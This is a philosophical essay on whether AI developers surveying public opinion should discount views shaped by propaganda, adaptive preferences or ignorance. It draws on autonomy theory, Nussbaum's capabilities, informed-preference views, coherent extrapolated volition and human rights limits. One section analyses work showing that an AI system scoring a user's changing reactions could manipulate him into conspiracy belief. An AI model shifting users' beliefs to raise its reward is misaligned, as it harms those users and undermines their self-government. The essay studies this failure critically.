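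Hyska (2023) argues in *Against Irrationalism in the Theory of Propaganda* that theories like this overlook propaganda that gives people good evidence. Some official messages are so absurd that hardly anyone believes them. She cites Lisa Wedeen's study of Syria under Hafiz al-Assad, where the state praised him as the country's "premier pharmacist" and claimed that he won 99.2 per cent of the vote. Such messages show that the government can broadcast nonsense and nobody can stop it. People who conclude that it could also crush them are reasoning well, and so are those who then keep quiet.

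Hyska also discusses "propaganda by the deed", a nineteenth-century anarchist idea. In 1877 protesters in Berne displayed a red flag and the police attacked them. The attack was evidence that Swiss workers were less free than they had supposed, and the anarchist Paul Brousse thought it taught them more than a pamphlet could because they saw this for themselves.

Hyska's examples are a good reason not to define propaganda by the irrationality of its audience, but they bear less directly on how to count sincere views. Someone who watches absurd praise of the president learns that dissent is dangerous, which encourages him to feign agreement (preference falsification). If his fear later turns into sincere agreement, that agreement rests on adaptation as well as on evidence of the state's power. Hyska also notes that the same message may intimidate one audience and persuade another.

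The viewer falls between the two accounts because the television misleads him, but he isn't being stupid or lazy when he believes it. An older definition by Sheryl Tuttle Ross helps here because it defines propaganda as an epistemically defective *message*. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* defends a refined version of her definition against philosophers who think propaganda can be neutral or even good. Hyska counts Ross among her opponents because Ross's definition also covers improper means of persuasion such as emotional arousal. But a message can be defective even if the person who believes it has reasoned well.

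A defender of discounting can argue that the governments of closed societies have corrupted their people's evidence, without claiming that those people think badly. This makes the position less insulting, but it also makes discounting look like an odd remedy. If people's reasoning is sound, giving them the missing facts would seem fairer than giving their views less weight.

In her chapter *Propaganda, Irrationality, and Group Agency*, Hyska suggests that propaganda mainly creates or destroys groups' ability to act together. If she is right, reweighting individuals' answers leaves much of the damage unrepaired. Thousands of residents might privately reject the survey item and never discover that others do too.

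### Every upbringing is unchosen

A Danish girl may have learned from her textbook that a free press is valuable, and accepted this as uncritically as a pupil who was taught the opposite. Neither of them chose their textbook. If an unchosen education is enough to discredit a view, almost nobody has a view worth counting.

The historical accounts avoid the simplest form of this objection. Christman grants that nobody is self-made. People pass his test if they would keep their values after looking honestly at how they got them, even if they didn't choose what shaped them. The Danish girl can examine how she got hers by reading attacks on journalists, hearing from people who distrust them, and finding out who wrote the curriculum. The pupil can do very little of this, and her teachers punished pupils who tried.

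That difference is real, but it is one of degree. Many Danes have never questioned what they learned about the press, and many people in closed societies have thought hard about censorship because it affects them every day. The tests may also rule out many opinions formed in democracies. Crisp devised the ice-cream example to criticise advertising, where he and Colburn both think this sort of persuasion is widespread.

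The objection also exposes a difficulty in Christman's theory. He wants to judge autonomy from the person's own point of view, because he thinks an outside standard of good reasons would not describe self-government. But he recognises that manipulators can give someone a perfectly coherent set of desires, and can even direct a whole life this way. The pupil's own reaction to her history therefore cannot settle whether she is autonomous. Somebody else has to decide whether her schooling was restrictive enough to disqualify that reaction, and Christman describes such schooling only in general terms. A developer would have to draw the line, and the weight given to views close to it would depend on a rather arbitrary judgement.

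This means a single cut-off between societies would be hard to defend, since the loyalist, the reader and the pupil all live in the same country. The pupil's education may still have been unacceptable, because blatant cases can be clear even when the boundary is vague.

### From lacking autonomy to losing weight

Even if the pupil's view fails every test, it doesn't follow that her answer should count for less. Colburn and Christman are trying to explain what it is for a person to govern her own life, and neither says how much weight to give people in a survey. Discounting her answer requires a further premise, such as "A view should carry full political weight only if the person holds it autonomously." Someone could accept any of these theories and reject that premise.

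Christman gives a reason not to discount views because of how they were formed. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge their own motives, so he asks why we should let them speak for themselves in politics. He prefers the view that political principles are legitimate only if the people who live under them can endorse them. On that view, a person speaks for herself because others owe her respect, whether or not she is the best judge of her interests. He imagines citizens telling each other, "you always get to speak for yourself on such matters." Poor self-knowledge would be a serious problem on the alternative view, that the point of politics is to add up everyone's interests accurately.

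This strongly supports giving the pupil a hearing, but only partly supports counting her vote. Christman is replying to worries about ordinary self-ignorance, and he still thinks that citizens need some competence and independence for their endorsement to serve its purpose. His theory is also about people deliberating together ("We are not merely counting votes"), whereas a developer who collects ten thousand ticks is mostly just counting votes.

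His theory does suggest that even if the pupil's approval is too weak to show that her government rules with free consent, that is no reason to take away her say. An AI developer could likewise refuse to claim that 80 per cent of the closed society freely supports a silent assistant, and still give each of those answers full weight.

Karavolas similarly worries that if we decide people with adaptive preferences lack autonomy, we may think ourselves entitled to withdraw political respect from them, many of whom are already oppressed. She argues that people can hold such preferences autonomously as long as they endorse them on reflection, so anyone who wants to override the preferences needs some other justification. Her argument concerns adaptation rather than propaganda, but it is just as reasonable to require a separate justification for overriding views shaped by propaganda.

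The best candidate for justifying a discount is the argument about multiplied influence. On this argument, other respondents lose influence when a government uses its monopoly to move 600 answers, and they can fairly complain. The argument doesn't rest on a defect in the pupil, so theories of autonomy are needed only to help identify the answers that the monopoly produced.

There is some precedent for disregarding what a person says because of how someone got her to say it. Courts can set aside a will if a relative or carer dominated the person who made it, even if she sincerely wanted its terms by the time she signed. But a judge hears evidence about that person, and the ruling affects only the will, not her standing in anything else. A survey team cannot examine each respondent like this. It could ask people whether they read the foreign press, but where doing so is illegal, readers would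 be wise to deny it, and the team would wrongly count them as non-readers.

If discounting is ever justified, it should apply to a person's views on particular questions rather than to all of her views. The state has told the pupil what to think about criticism of the government, but it has probably taught her nothing about whether an assistant should admit when it is unsure of a diagnosis, or how it should speak to someone whose father has just died. Her government gains no influence through her answers to those questions, so the argument from multiplied influence is no reason to discount them.

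## Discounting views because of what they say

State teaching shaped both the pupil's view of government critics and the Andhra Pradesh villagers' demand for clean water, yet hardly anyone would discount what the villagers said. A defender of the historical tests can look for a difference in the teaching, such as whether the learners could ask questions. A more obvious difference is that the villagers came to want something good, while the pupil came to want something bad.

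In philosophy, a substantive account is a theory that treats some preferences as defective because of their content, for example because they involve accepting one's own subordination. A developer who adopted such an account would pay much more attention to an answer's content than to its origin.

### Nussbaum's list

Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some of people's actual preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, collects her examples, which include girls who think that only their brothers have a claim to schooling. A government that aimed only to satisfy preferences could build schools just for boys, and everyone would be content.

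Nussbaum also rejects pure proceduralism, the idea that any preference is acceptable if the person formed it in the right way. Jessica Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) quotes her discussion of educational videos from SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women. The videos made women more aware of their options, and many people would say they helped women discover what they really wanted. Nussbaum asks what we would say if the videos had instead taught women to hide in the house all day, or that they were made to be physically abused. Nobody would call that progress, and she concludes that we approve of the real videos because we already believe that self-respect and economic independence are good.

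A proceduralist can reply that no decent procedure would allow a woman to be taught that she deserves abuse, because such teaching destroys her sense of her own worth. But as Nussbaum argues, anyone who designs a procedure to protect people's sense of worth has already made a judgement about what is good for them. She says that Elster, too, needs "a substantive theory of justice and central goods".

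Her own theory is a list of central capabilities, which are things that every person should have a real opportunity to do or be. It has ten headings:

- life
- bodily health
- bodily integrity
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, which includes planning one's own life
- affiliation, which includes living with others as an equal
- relations with other species
- play
- control over one's political and material environment

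When a society settles its basic principles, a preference formed by habit counts if it is for an item on this list, but not if it is for doing without one. We can also use the list to identify harmless adaptations. A child who stops wanting to fly like a bird has adapted to reality, and this is harmless because nobody has a claim to fly.

Nussbaum thinks a government must provide the opportunities on her list, but people may decide whether to use them. A person may fast for religious reasons as long as she could eat if she chose to, and a woman with a good school nearby may choose not to attend it.

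In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017), Baber replies that critics like Nussbaum misunderstand what preference utilitarians mean by a preference. Baber argues that someone who equates well-being with satisfied preferences can easily explain why poor women are badly off. This is convincing for women who still want what they lack and are making the best of poor options, but less so for a girl who has sincerely stopped wanting to go to school.

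### Khader's reason to start a conversation

The philosopher Serene Khader also looks at content, but she does not think that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she gives a definition with three parts:

- The preference is inconsistent with basic flourishing, which roughly means living well.
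- The person formed it in conditions that do not favour basic flourishing.
- We believe that she might change it if she examined it and experienced better conditions.

Khader deliberately keeps her idea of flourishing vague. She thinks an aid worker who suspects that a woman has an adaptive preference should talk with her rather than overrule her, and that together they should work out what a better life would be for her and what stands in its way.

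Such questions can reveal that the woman has been reasoning well. A malnourished mother who feeds her children first may care more about them than about herself, or she may expect them to look after her when she is old. Khader thinks that people like her are making reasonable choices from a bad set of options. Many people seem to agree. *Adaptive Preferences* surveyed people about a woman who endures domestic violence, and respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her and tended to see them as rational and free. The results show how people ordinarily use these words, but they can't settle whether the woman is autonomous.

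The reviewer objects that Khader's argument shows only that telling women to abandon their values may be disrespectful and ineffective, not that they hold those values autonomously. This seems right, but a developer could adopt Khader's practice without deciding whether the values are autonomous.

The third part of the definition is harder to apply in a survey because it requires a guess about what a person would think later. It also excludes anyone whose view would survive both scrutiny and better conditions, so a thoroughly indoctrinated woman might have no adaptive preference at all. Khader admits that people who really do not prefer flourishing are hard cases for her theory. Her method also requires a conversation, so a developer using it would have to interview people instead of tallying survey answers.

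### Accepting one's own subordination

Nussbaum asks which preferences should guide policy, while other feminist philosophers ask whether a woman can rationally or autonomously accept a subordinate place.

A wife might want to serve her husband because she thinks men matter more than women, even though she knows how other couples live, has no mental illness, and reasons carefully. Anita Superson argues in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests* (2005) that requiring such knowledge, mental health, and careful reasoning does not screen out what she calls deformed desires. She therefore adds a condition inspired by Kant, that the desire would be rational for someone who appreciated that she was worth as much as anyone else. The wife's desire fails because it rests on the belief that she is worth less. A woman who stays at home because she enjoys bringing up her children would presumably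 pass.

Natalie Stoljar reaches a similar conclusion about autonomy. She defends the "feminist intuition", roughly, that a preference is not autonomous if it depends on false and oppressive norms about women. Her best-known example comes from the sociologist Kristin Luker, who interviewed women who had knowingly risked unwanted pregnancies. Some of them thought a respectable woman should not plan for sex. They had weighed the costs and benefits, so they could pass many procedural tests of autonomy, but Stoljar thinks accepting this norm undermined their autonomy.

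*Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013) argues against both philosophers that outsiders cannot reliably tell which choices are deformed. For example, two women might follow the same rule about modest behaviour, one because she believes in it and the other because her family would punish her for breaking it.

### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Suppose a survey asks whether a free AI tutor should offer women who left school early the same lessons it offers men. One respondent left school at ten so that her brothers could continue. She sincerely answers no, because she thinks women like her deserve less schooling.

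All four philosophers can explain why her answer is troubling. Nussbaum would not let it affect whether women get the lessons. Khader would want someone to ask her about it, who might learn that she wants lessons but fears her husband's reaction. Her view fails Superson's test because she could not rationally hold it if she appreciated her own equal worth, and Stoljar would say that it depends on an oppressive norm. The developer also risks little by setting her answer aside, because she can ignore the tutor if she really has no use for it.

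Suppose the survey asks whether AI systems should help the police read the private messages of a religious minority. Another respondent, who does not belong to the minority, is healthy, well educated and comfortable. State television has told her for years that its members are planning attacks, and she answers yes.

Her answer is at least as worrying, but most of these accounts barely cover it. As far as she can see, she is not giving up any of her own capabilities. Khader's theory is about people whose preferences conflict with their own flourishing, and this citizen may be flourishing. Superson's test is whether she appreciates her own worth, and she does. Stoljar could say that she has accepted an oppressive norm, but the norm oppresses somebody else.

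This gap is unsurprising because the theories answered a question about victims. Feminist philosophers also study oppressors, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology* notes, and one could extend the theories to cover them. The reviewer of Khader's book suggests something similar, noting that adaptive preferences can harm others by reinforcing oppression. Superson's test could require people to appreciate everyone's equal worth. Nussbaum's list already covers the minority, since it entitles each of them to political freedom and protection from unjustified searches.

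But the extension changes the reason for discounting. The developer discounted the first respondent's view out of concern for what she would lose, but discounts the citizen's to protect other people from her. The same reason would apply to a Dane's approval. Giving some views less weight is a poor way to protect those people, because if reading their messages would wrong them, it would do so whether 5 per cent or 95 per cent of respondents approved. The developer seems to need a limit on outcomes instead, such as human rights.

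The developer also cannot always judge the citizen's answer by its content alone. The police may legitimately read the messages of people who really are planning attacks. Her answer is wrong partly because she falsely believes that a whole religious group is planning them.

### Contented disabled people

Anyone who judges preferences by a list of goods may misjudge people who live well without some of them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has raised this objection on behalf of disabled people. If everyone needs the use of their senses, bodily health and mobility, a deaf woman who is glad to be deaf seems to prefer a worse life. Nussbaum would then have to treat her contentment as a way of coping with misfortune, and set it aside. A developer who did the same would discount deaf people's answers to a survey on whether an assistant should describe deafness as something to cure, even though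 they know the subject better than anyone else.

Barnes proposes to distinguish facts about a person from wrongs that society does to her. Being a woman may make someone's life harder, but we do not distrust her when she says she is glad to be one. Barnes thinks disability is similar, and that we have reason to distrust a preference only when it results from something like captivity or abuse.

Begon replies differently, arguing that most disabled people already have the central capabilities and value them. Using one's senses need not mean using all five. Barnes herself quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, describing a world of touch that "breathes and throbs with life". Begon attributes much of what deaf people and wheelchair users do lack to badly designed schools and buildings, and few of these people say that being shut out is part of what they enjoy.

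This reply does not cover every case. Chronic pain and severe paralysis can remove a central capability no matter how society is organised. If someone with severe paralysis said that a good life does not require mobility, Begon would not let that opinion decide what others are entitled to. She denies that this insults the person, because a preference can be a good guide to someone's own interests but a bad guide to what justice requires. The mother who feeds her children first may be doing the best she can for herself and them, but her choice does not show that women are entitled to less food.

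The distinction is useful and makes discounting less insulting, but it may not satisfy everyone who loses a say. Terlazzo argues that respecting people involves more than leaving them free to act on their values. A state must also treat them as authorities on their own good, which it fails to do if it officially declares that a life guided by their considered values could never be good.

### What is left for the survey to find out

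Begon also identifies a circularity in Nussbaum's method. Nussbaum hopes that people from many cultures will come to agree on the list, and that their agreement will support it. But if only reliable preferences count towards the agreement, and a preference is reliable because it values the items on the list, then agreement is guaranteed.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 respondents say that every country needs a free press and 400 disagree. If the developer discards the 400 because of what they said, the remaining respondents are unanimous. They would also be unanimous if only 50 of the 1,000 had been in favour.

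In later work, Nussbaum answers that the moral argument comes first and people's desires play only a modest supporting role. Her position is consistent, but a developer who follows it should not claim that the public chose the AI system's values, because the developer chose them, perhaps for excellent reasons.

Begon tries to avoid the circularity by asking whether people have *had* a capability, rather than whether they value it. If a woman thinks earning her own living is unimportant, her opinion counts in deciding whether that opportunity is essential only if she has had the chance to do it. People can now reject an item on the list and still have their views counted, so the survey could produce a surprising result. But the test still depends partly on people's circumstances. A Dane's view that a free press is unnecessary would count, while the same view from a woman in a closed society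 would not. Terlazzo makes a similar complaint about one reading of Nussbaum, on which a woman whose view began in deprivation can regain her authority on the subject only by changing her mind, while a more privileged person with the same opinion keeps hers.

A survey can still help with any question that Nussbaum's list leaves open, such as what an assistant should do when a user's religious fast threatens her health. A survey can also show designers that they have misunderstood an item on the list. Designers who took "senses" to mean all five would learn otherwise from deaf and blind respondents, but only if they read those responses before deciding which responses to discount.

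## Counting what people would think if they were better informed

If the viewer's answer is mistaken, it is because state television has kept facts from him. Many philosophers and economists would give full weight to what he would say if he had the relevant facts and reasoned well about them, rather than give less weight to what he says now. This is his informed preference, and Harsanyi's "true preferences" are one version of this idea.

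The proposal appeals to people who dislike discounting. Everyone's view has equal weight, a misinformed Dane gets the same treatment as the viewer, and the developer doesn't need a list of what is good for people. But nobody has given the answer that the developer would count, so someone has to work out what it would be.

### What facts can correct

Suppose the woman who agrees with the survey item does so because she accepts two premises:

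- Criticism of the government leads to disorder.
- Order matters more than open criticism.

The premise about disorder is a factual claim, so information can correct it. She might learn that newspapers in a neighbouring country reported cracks in a dam, that the government repaired it, and that nobody rioted. If many such cases persuade her that criticism rarely leads to disorder, she loses her reason for agreeing with the item. She still thinks order matters more than open criticism, but she no longer thinks she has to choose between them.

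Suppose instead that good research showed that open criticism makes riots slightly more likely but also makes it much harder for officials to hide their negligence. Two people could accept these findings and still disagree about the item. One would accept an occasional riot for safer dams, while the other, who has lived through a civil war, would not. Neither has made a factual mistake, so an accurate estimate of their informed views would still put them on opposite sides.

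A survey could also ask about the premises behind the item. Suppose 1,000 people agree with the item, and 400 of them say they would still agree if criticism never led to disorder. If people have judged themselves correctly, correcting the premise about disorder could change at most 600 answers. Experiments could measure how many it would actually change.

Facts and values are not always easy to separate. If the pupil has learned to call any street protest "disorder", footage of a peaceful march would only confirm her factual premise. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a bare preference leaves out much of what those values mean. A ticked box, for example, would not show what the pupil means by "disorder". Her value premise may also depend on other facts. If she values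 order because her textbook blamed an old famine on a free press, learning more accurate history might change her values too.

### Whether information can change values

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that facts could correct desires directly. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagined a person repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind, at moments when they could affect what she wants. He called this "cognitive psychotherapy" and counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. Brandt expected it to weaken desires that come from false beliefs, from artificial teaching by parents or culture, or from early deprivation, so his test applies to desires shaped by propaganda or poverty.

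The pupil's dislike of government critics might fade if she often thought about real critics who were ordinary, harmless people, or it might persist because she learned it at six and her teachers reinforced it for years. If no amount of information would remove the dislike, it is rational by Brandt's definition. This is awkward, because the more thorough the indoctrination, the more likely its effects are to pass his test. The requirement of vividness is also a problem, because someone may come to care more about order after repeatedly picturing a burning shop, or less after repeatedly picturing a journalist's prison cell.

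Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want in his situation. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would advise him to drink clear fluids. Using the informed person's advice is better than copying his wants, because someone who knows everything has no use for a newspaper but might still advise his ignorant self to read one.

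The viewer's adviser would probably want him to hear about the flood. But the adviser would also know whether the police read people's conversations with AI assistants and, if they do, might prefer the assistant to keep quiet. That would be good advice for the viewer but a poor basis for a rule that also governs assistants in Denmark.

The political theorist Robert Goodin wrote more directly about collective decisions. In *Laundering Preferences* (1986), he defended removing or ignoring some preferences before adding up the rest. Laundering includes correcting for ignorance and also leaving out spiteful wishes, as Harsanyi does. Goodin argued that laundering can respect people, because they have preferences about their own preferences and may not want all of them to count. He also thought that people launder their own preferences when they take part in politics, where they are more likely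 to act on their ethical views than on their private interests. Doing so might lead someone to drop a selfish reason for agreeing with the item, but it would do little to change the pupil's answer, because she already sees silence about the government as a public duty.

### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious version of the proposal comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who asked what a superintelligent AI should be built to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is to take box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

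Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should work out humanity's volition and act on it where people's volitions agree. It would ask what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". He describes three ways in which the answer might be unclear:

- **Spread** means that a person's volition is unpredictable, because it could develop in several directions.
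- **Muddle** means that it is inconsistent, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana.
- **Distance** measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as she is now.

The distance is short if the woman would change her answer as soon as she heard about the flood, and medium if she would change it only after years of education and argument. If the distance is long, she would be unable to understand her own volition.

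The AI would consider the strength and clarity of a preference as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted people's volitions to be able to prevent something more easily than bring it about, although he had already begun to doubt whether such rules belonged in the initial design.

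This goes well beyond supplying facts. Someone who had "grown up farther together" with the rest of humanity would no longer have grown up in a closed society, because she would have spent years arguing with outsiders. The Dane would change too. Yudkowsky's procedure might therefore correct for the pupil's schooling where Brandt's test fails to, but only because it replaces part of her upbringing.

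Yudkowsky hoped that even enemies could accept this method. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to worry that they might be wrong. He thinks they would advise an atheist programmer to extrapolate everyone's volition, because they expect humanity to end up embracing Islam. The atheist expects a different result. The example makes a good case for fairness between rival programmers, but they may agree only because none of them knows the result yet. If a government learned that its citizens' extrapolated volitions rejected its rule, it would probably say the machine had made a mistake.

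The method also does not guarantee protection for minorities. Yudkowsky admits that an extrapolated majority might vote to exclude everyone else. He refused to write a bill of rights into the initial design because he expected at least three of any ten rights he chose to be wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the outcome and decide whether to switch the system off. The religious minority in the earlier example would want more protection than this.

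### Whether there is one informed view to find

All these versions assume there is a fact about what a person would want if she were informed. David Sobel questioned this in a 1994 paper on theories that define well-being by full information. He argued that a person may need to know first-hand what two ways of life are like to compare them properly. But some experiences depend on ignorance. Someone who remembers what the outside world offers can't know first-hand what it is like to be an Amish person unaware of it. Similarly, someone who knows about the flood can't fully recover what it was like to trust state television.

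Sobel doubted that the woman would gain one reliable standpoint for comparing possible lives if she lived each in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and remembered them all at the end. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that what a life is like also depends on the character of the person living it. A being who could appreciate every possible life would need to be very different from the actual woman, who might reasonably ask why its opinion should count as hers.

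The order in which people learn the same facts can also change the views they end up with. Suppose the woman first hears about the flood and later learns that a foreign government funds some of the critics. She may decide that the critics were right anyway. If she hears about the funding first, she may dismiss the flood report as foreign propaganda and keep looking for reasons to doubt it.

Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and says that different versions of Fred would probably design different AIs after years of study. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, develops the objection by contrasting a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who is curious about a mathematical game. It is hard to say which of the scientist's interests were already implicit in the hunter-gatherer's wants.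 Yudkowsky proposes measuring how much the results vary and leaving options open where they vary widely. That is sensible, but the method might then give little guidance on the most disputed questions.

These objections are much stronger against full information than against modest corrections. A person can learn that officials hid a death toll without living every possible life. If the woman would change her mind about the item whichever newspaper she read first, the developer has fairly good evidence of her informed view.

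### Who gets to do the idealising

The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash has warned that highly idealised preferences invite paternalism. A patient can check a planner's correction of her false belief about a medicine, but she can check very little if the planner also imagines her with perfect reasoning, complete information and better motives. The planner may then substitute his own judgement for hers, and she can't easily object, because he can attribute any objection to her lack of information.

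Yudkowsky was aware of this danger. He thinks a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should go no further. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better than he did and acted on his behalf. He was willing to let a superintelligent AI extrapolate further because humans are bad at it and too fond of interfering in other people's lives. The people who run AI surveys are human, so by his standard they should make only corrections that respondents would readily accept. The easiest way to identify those corrections is to tell respondents the facts and ask them again.

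*A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* replies to five objections to these theories, including that reconstructing people's informed preferences is unfeasible. It concludes that philosophers and economists may rely on the theories, but allows that serious conceptual and practical challenges remain. A theory can be right about what makes people well off even if nobody can measure informed preferences accurately, but a developer who wants to replace 600 answers also needs accurate measurements.

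### When the AI changes the person it learns from

The informed self discussed so far is hypothetical, but an AI assistant that talks to the woman every day could change what she thinks. Its designers must then decide which of her views it should serve. Carroll, Foote and colleagues made this problem precise in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024).

In the standard mathematical model, an AI system takes an action in each state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the result. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected total score. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which includes her beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the world. If *s* is the state, *a* the action and *t* the time step, a system that serves the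 person's original views maximises the expected value of

Σ R<sub>θ₀</sub>(*s<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*, *s<sub>t+1</sub>*),

where θ₀ is her cognitive state at the start. Replacing θ₀ with her final state θ<sub>H</sub> lets her later self judge everything, including what the system did to change her.

Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still dislikes conspiracy theories when he judges it, but each later one scores +100. Over three steps the total is 100, so a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for the system, and the table shows what it would do under each if Bob starts out disliking conspiracy theories.

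| Objective | Whose evaluation decides | What happens to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | The system converts him if it plans more than two steps ahead |
| Final | Bob's at the end | The system converts him |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | The system leaves him alone |
| Natural shifts | Bob's as it would have developed without the system | The system leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | Bob's at each moment, but the system may not change how his views develop | The system leaves him alone |
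| Myopic | Bob's right now, ignoring the future | The system leaves him alone |
| Privileged | One view that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers' choice |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every view Bob could come to hold, compared with doing nothing | The system leaves him alone |

Leaving Bob alone seems right. But suppose the person is instead the woman in the closed society, who dislikes criticism of her government, and the system could show her accurate reports about the flood. If she would be glad afterwards to have seen them, the numbers could be the same as in Bob's case, and the objectives that protected him would keep her uninformed. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make the influence look desirable. A designer therefore can't use the model to determine whether the earlier or the later self should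 judge. Someone has to decide whether the influence was legitimate, which brings back the disputes about indoctrination and autonomy.

The person's "natural" development, meaning what she would have come to think without the AI system, is a particularly awkward standard here because in a closed society the government would have kept shaping her views. Serving only her initial view has a similar problem, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one.

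They classify coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective, because it chooses one standpoint as correct. They do not object to this if the standpoint leads to good behaviour, but choosing it requires a moral judgement. Their own proposal, in the last row, allows influence only if none of the person's possible selves would prefer the system to have done nothing. This is safe, but often so cautious that the system may do nothing. They conclude that designers face a trade-off between such caution and making difficult judgements about which influence is acceptable.

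### Agreeing on rules instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those norms. This approach would replace the search for the right set of preferences. A tutor, a news assistant and a government help desk could then have different rules about political criticism.

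A survey should therefore ask people how a good assistant should behave, rather than what they want overall. The woman might prefer, all things considered, that nobody criticised her government. She might also accept that a good news assistant should report criticism accurately to users who ask for it, just as she might expect a librarian to fetch a book she disapproves of. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that current methods confuse these two kinds of judgement. If people can agree on what the assistant should do, the developer does not have to decide what the woman would think after years of study.

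But people negotiate with the information they have. A woman who has never heard of the flood may not ask for a rule that would have helped her learn about it, and Robeyns's worry about low aspirations applies too. Officials might also choose who speaks for the closed society. Theories that ask what people could accept on fair terms reduce these problems, but they bring back some idealisation, since somebody has to say what fair terms would be. The approach works best when the parties disagree about values but already know the relevant facts.

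### An estimated view and one that people reach themselves

A developer could try to predict the woman's informed view from what similar people think after learning more, or invite her to learn and discuss the facts herself. Even if both methods produced the same answer, only the second would let her reach it through her own judgment. Similarly, a court wouldn't send a defendant to prison on a statistician's prediction of the jury's verdict, however accurate, because the jurors have to hear the evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

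Deliberation also lets people correct the organisers. The woman might point out that the briefing left out a riot in her home town, or give a reason for silence that the developer had never considered.

Elster's worry about conformity applies to deliberation too, and the organisers decide which facts people see and in what order. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that asking people for their preferences helps form those preferences, so a long discussion would shape people's views as well as uncover them. An honest discussion may also be impossible where criticising the government is a crime. Emigrants can talk more freely, but they may differ from the people who stayed.

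Some methods combine the two. In a deliberative poll, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of people answer a survey, read balanced briefings, discuss them in small groups and question experts, then answer the survey again. The participants reach their own views, but when the organisers say that the whole public would have changed its mind in the same way, they are estimating the views of everyone who did not take part.

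An AI developer could use such a sample to check its predictions. Suppose it predicts that 300 of the 600 people whose agreement depends on the factual premise would change their answers if they knew more. It could choose 60 of the 600 at random, inform them, and ask them again, expecting about 30 to change their answers. If only five do, the prediction was probably wrong. If nobody can run this check safely, the developer can publish its estimate next to the original answers, so readers can tell the estimate from what respondents said.

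## Letting human rights set the limits and counting every view within them

A developer has to make claims about the viewer's mind to estimate what he would think if he knew about the flood. It can avoid this by adopting a human rights floor, which is a set of rights that no majority view may override, and giving everyone's present answer full weight in deciding everything else.

In an earlier example, schools had taught people that a small religious group worked for a foreign enemy, and 70 per cent of respondents said an assistant should refuse to help the group organise meetings. Under this approach, the developer counts and publishes all the answers, then builds an assistant that helps the group anyway. The developer doesn't need to know which respondents believe the story, or why. Similarly, a constitutional court can strike down a popular law without giving the law's supporters fewer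 votes in the next election.

One of the 70 per cent may complain that her answer had no effect. She is right about that question, and the developer should have told her beforehand that the survey could not decide it. But the same answer from a Dane had no effect either, and on every other question her answer counts as much as his. The developer has still judged which outcomes are unacceptable, but not whose thinking is defective.

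### Rights that different societies can accept

Like Nussbaum's list of capabilities, a list of rights needs a justification that doesn't come from counting people's views. John Rawls offered one in *The Law of Peoples* (1999). He asked what liberal democracies could agree on with "decent" societies, which consult their people and are not aggressive but may organise politics around a religion. His short list of human rights includes rights to life and subsistence, freedom from slavery and forced labour, personal property, similar treatment of similar cases under the law, and enough liberty of conscience to protect freedom of religion and thought. Rawls argued that a society could accept these rights without becoming liberal, and that they also bind governments that reject them.

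Gabriel applies this kind of argument to AI. He uses Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people agree on principles for a limited subject while having different reasons for them. One person may support human rights because she thinks life is sacred, another because he sees them as a contract between citizens and the state. Gabriel first considers aligning each AI system with the principles of justice in the society that uses it. He then gives three reasons to look for global principles as well:

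- Some practices are oppressive even where most people support them.
- Societies with different ideas of justice can come into conflict even if none of those ideas is oppressive.
- AI may be difficult to divide along national borders, as the internet has been.

The first reason is the important one here, because it allows a limit to hold against a local majority.

Propaganda creates a problem for any limit that rests on agreement. Suppose 90 per cent of people accept that nobody should be punished for their religion, and a large government then teaches the opposite until only 60 per cent accept it. If the right gets its authority from agreement, that teaching has weakened the right. A defender could say that the new dissenters don't count, but that would require the judgements about people's minds that this approach was meant to avoid. It seems better to base the right on something else,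 such as what persecution does to its victims. Agreement would still be useful, because it makes the limit less of an imposition and easier to maintain.

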